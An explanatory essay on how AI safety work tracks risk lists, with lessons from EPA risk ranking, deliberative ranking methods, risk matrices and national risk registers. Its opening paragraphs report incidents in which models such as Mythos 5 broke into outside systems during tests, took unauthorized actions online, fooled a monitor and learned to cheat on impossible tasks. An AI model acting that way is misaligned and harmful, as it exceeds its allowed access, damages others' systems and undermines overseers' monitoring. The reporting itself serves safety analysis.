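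When the label for the incident changed, the work changed too, though not completely. In July, Anthropic planned mostly to secure and monitor its tests, but also promised more training to address how far Mythos 5 had gone to upload the package. In September, it reported new tests of behavior before release, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model can't solve without going out of bounds. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An investigator who had settled on "faulty test setup" as the explanation would have had little reason to compare the models this way.

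A label can lead to a remedy that works even if it explains the event badly. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, so exceptional hacking ability explains little of what happened. Yet Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended. But sealing would not have prevented a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorized actions online.

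The headings also interact. Monitoring is a remedy for a faulty setup, but one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's biased reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Impossible tasks also link two of the three headings. A model that can't reach its target in a test may look elsewhere, and Anthropic has found that training on tasks a model can solve only by cheating contributes a lot to misaligned behavior. When the company reviewed its training tasks in April, it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as these. Checking that every task has a legitimate solution would therefore help under both headings, and a team responsible for only one might undervalue this work.

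### Other explanations for the pattern

Measurability explains the benchmarks fairly well. A computer can instantly mark answers to factual questions, whereas testing whether a model evades oversight requires a realistic environment and a careful reading of what the model did. Measurability explains the policy documents less well, because competitive dynamics and lack of transparency are both hard to measure but appear in 251 and 163 of the federal documents, respectively, and 44% of the documents on transparency contain detailed measures.

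The availability of existing material probably also affects where safety work goes. MMLU, which draws on existing academic and professional exams, supplies 59% of the benchmark questions. Hung and colleagues suggest something similar for policy, where privacy and security fit established types of regulation. This could explain why so many documents mention these two risks, but not why so few of those documents address them in detail. Only 26% of the documents that mention privacy and 22% of those that mention AI security have detailed measures, compared with 43% for unfair discrimination.

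Franklin emphasizes commercial interest. Companies' frameworks are strong on technical safety, which lets them keep releasing models, and weak on problems that companies contribute to, such as market concentration and job losses. A company is unlikely to write binding rules about its own market power. This explanation is persuasive for company policies, but federal documents neglect the same risks, and governments don't profit from market concentration in the way companies do. Lobbying could explain the federal neglect. So could the difficulty of agreeing on a fair distribution of AI's benefits, which is the explanation Hung and colleagues offer.

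There is less evidence about the effects of skills and funders. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials may write vaguely because they know their technical expertise is limited, and a machine-learning researcher is better equipped to study a model than to reform competition law. But none of these studies recorded who did the work or what training they had. Funders' views could matter a lot, since a call for proposals can create a field in a year or two. Testing this would require dated grant records with the text of each call and the applications that funders rejected. Without the rejected applications, no one could tell whether funders ignored a topic or researchers never proposed it.

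Events may be the most important influence on which safety work gets done. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began its own review and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Governments also respond to events. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* points out that it took a cybersecurity scare over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to produce an executive order on early government access to advanced models. Cyberattacks had already been on most risk lists for years.

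### Why a match would not prove much

Even if safety work did follow the lists closely, the same priorities could have produced both. Sometimes the subject alone explains a match. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that policy documents mention risks most often in connection with deploying and operating AI systems, which fits the MIT repository, where 62% of entries concern risks after deployment. But most people encounter AI systems only after deployment, so anyone thinking about harm would tend to focus there even without a list.

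Safety work can also shape the lists. The repository draws on government documents, and researchers who have built a test for a danger have good reason to recommend that those documents include it. The counting method also makes the work and the lists look more alike, because when coders sort documents into 24 subdomains, work that fits none of them is left out of the results.

Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, five months before the EU code was finished, so the final code can't have prompted them. Cyberattacks also aren't among the main categories in the company's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so a danger can evidently get a great deal of testing without having its own threshold.

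Earlier priorities may still affect how quickly people can respond to an event. Anthropic was able to identify its first three incidents within a day of starting its review only because it had kept records of more than 141,000 cyber test runs. A company that had never considered cyberattacks worth testing would have had no such records, although its models would also have had fewer chances to break into anything during a test.

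## What other fields learned from ranking risks

Environmental regulators, engineers and emergency planners ranked very different dangers against one another long before anyone did so for AI. Some of them also studied how their categories and scoring methods affected the results.

### The EPA ranks 31 problems

In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the problems the agency might work on. They ranked 31 areas, from indoor radon to oil spills, and published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987). Separate groups ranked the areas by cancer risk, other health risks, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to buildings, and the four rankings were never combined. No area ranked high on all four or low on all four, so a single overall ranking would have depended heavily on which kind of harm people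 considered most important.

The agency's policy director described the project in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987). The table shows some of the mismatches between risk, spending and public concern.

| Problem | Risk according to EPA staff | EPA effort | Public concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
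| Worker exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

The public's views come from polls that used somewhat different categories, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's estimates of risk.

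That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. A problem could rank low because EPA was already working hard on it. Morgenstern thought this was true of water pollution from factories and cities, but not of hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even without much past effort. EPA could use the ranking to find problems that might need more work, but not to decide where it could safely do less.

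The staff had drawn the 31 areas mainly to match EPA's existing programs and the laws behind them. This made the results easier to use in budget decisions, but the cancer group reported that the boundary of each area "strongly influenced its ranking". For example, the six common air pollutants that EPA regulates together, such as ozone and soot, ranked only 22nd for cancer. The group had counted the cancer-causing particles and vapors under "hazardous/toxic air pollutants", which ranked 6th, although EPA controlled them through its rules on the common pollutants. If the group had counted them with the common pollutants, that area would have ranked much higher.

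The group also used different methods to estimate risk in different areas. Abandoned hazardous waste sites ranked above drinking water, even though most of the estimated risk from those sites came from drinking contaminated groundwater. The group based its drinking water estimate on substances that surveys had found in public supplies, but for the waste sites it extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000.

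EPA's cancer group handled double counting more openly than most AI risk lists do. It noted possible double counting for 12 of the 26 areas it gave a numbered rank, and named the other areas involved. It also declined to rank discharges into wetlands and coastal waters because it had already counted those risks elsewhere.

EPA then asked a committee of 39 outside experts to review the work. In EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), they objected that the 31 areas mixed pollutants, sources of pollution, and the people exposed to it, a problem that NIST's list of generative AI risks shares. They also pointed out that EPA's list omitted the loss of habitats and genetic diversity, which they considered very serious. No EPA program corresponded to either, so a list based on programs was likely to miss them.

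According to Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, all ten of EPA's regional offices and many states carried out their own versions of the ranking. The original ranking's effect on EPA's own spending is harder to establish. In 1991, *Environmental Protection*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, still recommended that EPA work with Congress to move resources toward greater risks. EPA had begun to consider risk when it planned its budget, but a better list could do little about the legal limits on its choices. About a dozen separate laws set most of its duties, and it could move only up to $1 million between parts of a program budget without formal approval from Congress.

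### What makes a good set of categories

Suppose solvent leaks from a landfill into a well, and people who drink the water get cancer. An analyst could file this risk under its source (industrial waste), its pathway (drinking water), its harm (cancer) or the body responsible (the office that cleans up waste sites). Different users need different categories. A water utility needs risks grouped by pathway so that it can see everything that could reach its customers, while an official dividing a budget needs categories that match the offices receiving the money.

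A list's level of detail also affects its ranking. Hammitt points out that air pollution might rank high as a single category, but that if it were split into ozone, particles, carbon monoxide and other pollutants, some would rank high and others low. Particles could be split again by size, and there is no natural place to stop.

*Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) argues that choosing categories requires value judgments that can affect the ranking. It suggests that most agencies start from what enters the environment, such as a pollutant, or from the event that sets off the harm, and then adjust the categories for other needs.

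They also list criteria for a good set of risk categories. It should cover every relevant risk, count none of them twice, and group together risks that people can compare on the same terms. Its categories should fit the organization's legal duties and available data, and lead to actions someone can take. There should be enough categories to direct the work precisely but few enough for people to rank. The set should also be easy to understand and fair to the groups affected.

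Morgan and colleagues warn against a "lamp-post" effect, in which people divide well-understood risks more finely than poorly understood ones. This warning is especially relevant to AI. People tend to spread money across whatever categories they are given (partition dependence), so the extra categories could attract extra money to the risks that researchers already understand best.

No set of categories can fully pass all these tests. EPA's 31 areas fitted its programs, but they overlapped and left gaps. A cleaner classification might have assigned one risk to three offices, none of which considered itself responsible. Morgan and colleagues therefore recommend considering several ways of dividing the risks before settling on one. They think repeating the whole ranking with different categories would be useful, but doubt that agencies would have the money or patience. For AI, a university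 or another group could do this instead, by re-sorting a government's list by source or by harm and asking a similar panel to rank the new version.

The differences between the state projects suggest that this would be worth trying. Konisky compared their rankings of health risks and wrote that differences in project design had a "profound impact" on the results. But the states also differed in their pollution and in who took part, so comparing their projects can't isolate the effect of the categories.

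### The Carnegie Mellon ranking method

A group based at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more careful way to rank risks. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, explain that earlier projects had described risks in widely varying ways, and that nobody had checked whether their rankings were valid or repeatable. The method has five steps:

1. Define the set of risks to compare.
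2. Choose the attributes that matter, such as deaths, economic damage and scientific uncertainty.
3. Describe every risk in terms of the same attributes, on summary sheets with a standard layout.
4. Hold workshops in which people rank the risks.
5. Analyze the rankings.

Most of the new ideas are in the workshops. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, from which the organizers calculate a second ranking. Someone who gives most weight to deaths but has ranked a deadly hazard near the bottom will see the conflict and can revise either the ranking or the weights. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking. Afterward, each person makes a final ranking, which can differ from the group's. Slides by RAND describe workshops for 8 to 20 people that last five or six hours.

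The calculation is meant to help people think. Fischhoff (2013), who helped design the method, lists "Aid, not replace judgment" among its principles.

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at an invented middle school. Their direct rankings were reasonably consistent with the calculated rankings, and they were highly satisfied with the process and its results. Different people and groups produced similar rankings, even though they did not always agree on how much each attribute mattered. A trial in China, reported in *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks*, also found consistent rankings, satisfied participants, and agreement that grew during the exercise.

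*Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (Lundberg, 2013) applied the method to ten disasters, accidents and attacks. Members of the public ranked pandemic influenza first, followed by hurricanes and earthquakes, and put cyberattacks last. They disagreed most about nuclear terrorism and toxic chemical accidents, which have severe consequences and very uncertain probabilities. Agreement increased during the workshops. Participants found the discussions open to different views, and they supported the group's ranking even when they did not think it represented their own concerns. They were a convenience sample, so the ranking is weak evidence of what Americans in general think.

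Agreement and satisfaction make officials more likely to adopt a ranking, but they don't show that it is right. People who read the same summary sheets may agree partly because they share the same information, including its mistakes. The discussion also begins after someone has chosen the categories, so a group can deliberate well about a badly divided list. Lundberg adds that planners would still have to compare remedies.

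### Why risk matrices can get the order wrong

A much quicker and more common tool is the *risk matrix*, a grid that grades likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each box has a color, usually from green for low risk to red for high. Pickering writes in *Risk Matrices* that people use matrices to rank risks, justify proposals, and show that a safety measure has worked.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix splits likelihood into low and high at 50%, and damage into low and high at $50 million. A risk that is low on both is green, one that is high on both is red, and the rest are yellow.

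| Risk | Likelihood | Damage | Color | Expected damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | $35 million | Green | $14 million |
| B | 60% | $15 million | Yellow | $9 million |
| C | 10% | $65 million | Yellow | $6.5 million |

The matrix ranks A last, although A has the largest expected damage. In this example, the likelihood in percent and the damage in millions of dollars add up to 75, so the more damaging risks are less likely. Every risk that fits this pattern has an expected damage of more than $12.5 million if it is green and less if it is yellow. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases because someone who used the colors to choose between a green risk and a yellow one would always choose wrongly, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

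Adding more boxes reduces the errors but can't remove them. Take two boxes side by side, where the right-hand one covers greater damage and has a more serious color. A risk in the top right corner of the left box causes almost as much damage as one in the bottom left corner of the right box and is much more likely, so its expected damage is larger even though its color is less serious. The same argument works for boxes stacked vertically. Any matrix with more than one color has at least one pair of neighbors like this, so it will misrank some pairs of risks.

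People who use matrices have two reasonable replies. Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. The other reply is that the worst errors may be rare in practice. Public health researchers tested Cox's argument on infections from blood transfusions, where the more severe infections were less frequent. They confirmed that the matrix could mislead but found that the problem was limited in practice.

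How much the problem matters therefore depends on which risks are being ranked. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* points out that in terrorism assessments the most damaging events are often the least likely, which is the pattern that causes the worst errors. AI risk lists probably have this pattern too, since they include common, limited harms such as biased decisions and rare, enormous ones such as engineered pandemics.

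Some AI risk assessments already use a matrix. In the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues, the top likelihood level runs from about 9% to 50%, so one scenario could be more than five times as likely as another with the same rating. That is precise enough for finding the scenarios that need a closer look, but not for deciding which of two similar scenarios should get funding.

### National risk registers and the single scenario

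Many governments keep lists of the emergencies they might face. In 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security asked RAND to identify the greatest natural and human-made risks to the country (RAND, 2018). The UK publishes a National Risk Register, which combines several of the formats used in AI risk lists. It divides risks into categories, gives each risk a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and places that scenario on a matrix of likelihood and impact.

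The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much can depend on the scenario a risk register uses. The UK's 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza, with an estimate of up to 750,000 deaths, and for other emerging infectious diseases, with an estimate of up to 100. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, but its scale was much closer to that of the influenza entry. Someone who used the two entries to plan would have prepared for a huge outbreak of flu and a small outbreak of any other emerging disease.

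The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its first report (2024), found that planners had relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. They had concentrated on coping with a disease instead of stopping its spread, and had not adequately considered how risks were connected. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk and analyzing how risks could combine to make an emergency worse. The Royal Academy of Engineering had made similar suggestions when it reviewed the government's method. By 2023, entries in the register also described variations on the main scenario.

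This is some of the best evidence that the format of a risk list can affect real preparations, though it isn't conclusive. Flu had caused the worst pandemic of the previous century, so planners might have concentrated on it whatever the register looked like. The inquiry also judged the planning in hindsight, and knowing which disease arrived makes any other choice of scenario look worse.

A matrix makes connections between risks particularly easy to miss, because it shows each risk as a separate dot. For example, a power cut during a pandemic has no dot unless someone adds the combination as a new risk.

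### Which lessons apply to AI

The lessons about categories apply to AI almost unchanged, because they don't depend on accident records. People who write AI risk lists could note beside each entry which other entries it overlaps with, as the cancer group did. In the Delphi survey, such a note would have shown readers that "dangerous capabilities" overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks". Panels could also rank deaths, economic losses and damage to democracy separately, as EPA's groups did with their four kinds of risk, before anyone combines them into one score.

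The distinction between original risk and the risk that remains after safeguards also matters. If a company's safeguards against biological misuse work, that risk should move down the company's list. Someone who then cut the safeguards because the risk ranked low would make the mistake Morgenstern warned about.

The UK's experience suggests that companies following the EU code should write several different scenarios for each risk. Otherwise, a company might prepare for outsiders using its model for cyberattacks but not for the model itself breaking into a computer system during a test. Cox's argument also applies in full, because it depends only on the shape of the boxes.

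The numerical estimates are much harder to copy for AI. EPA's estimate that indoor radon causes 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year used data on people who had been exposed. For many chemicals EPA had only animal experiments, but the results stayed relevant because a chemical such as benzene does not change over decades. An AI model may be obsolete within months, and its successor may have different abilities and safeguards.

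Estimating the risk of rare disasters is difficult even when the underlying conditions are stable. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that 50 to 100 years of river measurements can support only a very uncertain estimate of a 1,000-year flood. Scientists can add evidence of floods from before measurements began, or data from nearby rivers. AI researchers can study near misses and other technologies, but they don't have a long historical record of advanced AI to examine.

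EPA's experts were often in a similar position, however. They ranked worker exposure to chemicals as the top cancer risk, tied with radon, although they could attribute only about 250 cases a year to this exposure. That figure covered just four of the more than 20,000 substances workers might encounter, so the experts had to judge how dangerous the rest were. Morgenstern reports that the scientists initially found such leaps of judgment very disturbing but were satisfied with the rankings by the end. AI experts can evidently work this way too, though the confidence they gain may not make them more accurate.

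The Carnegie Mellon method could help such a panel, but its summary sheets would need frequent revision. The people in Lundberg's workshops ranked cyberattacks last, but they did so in or before 2013, when no AI system could break into a company's network by itself. A government could repeat a one-day workshop every few months if someone first rewrote the sheets to describe what the latest models can do.
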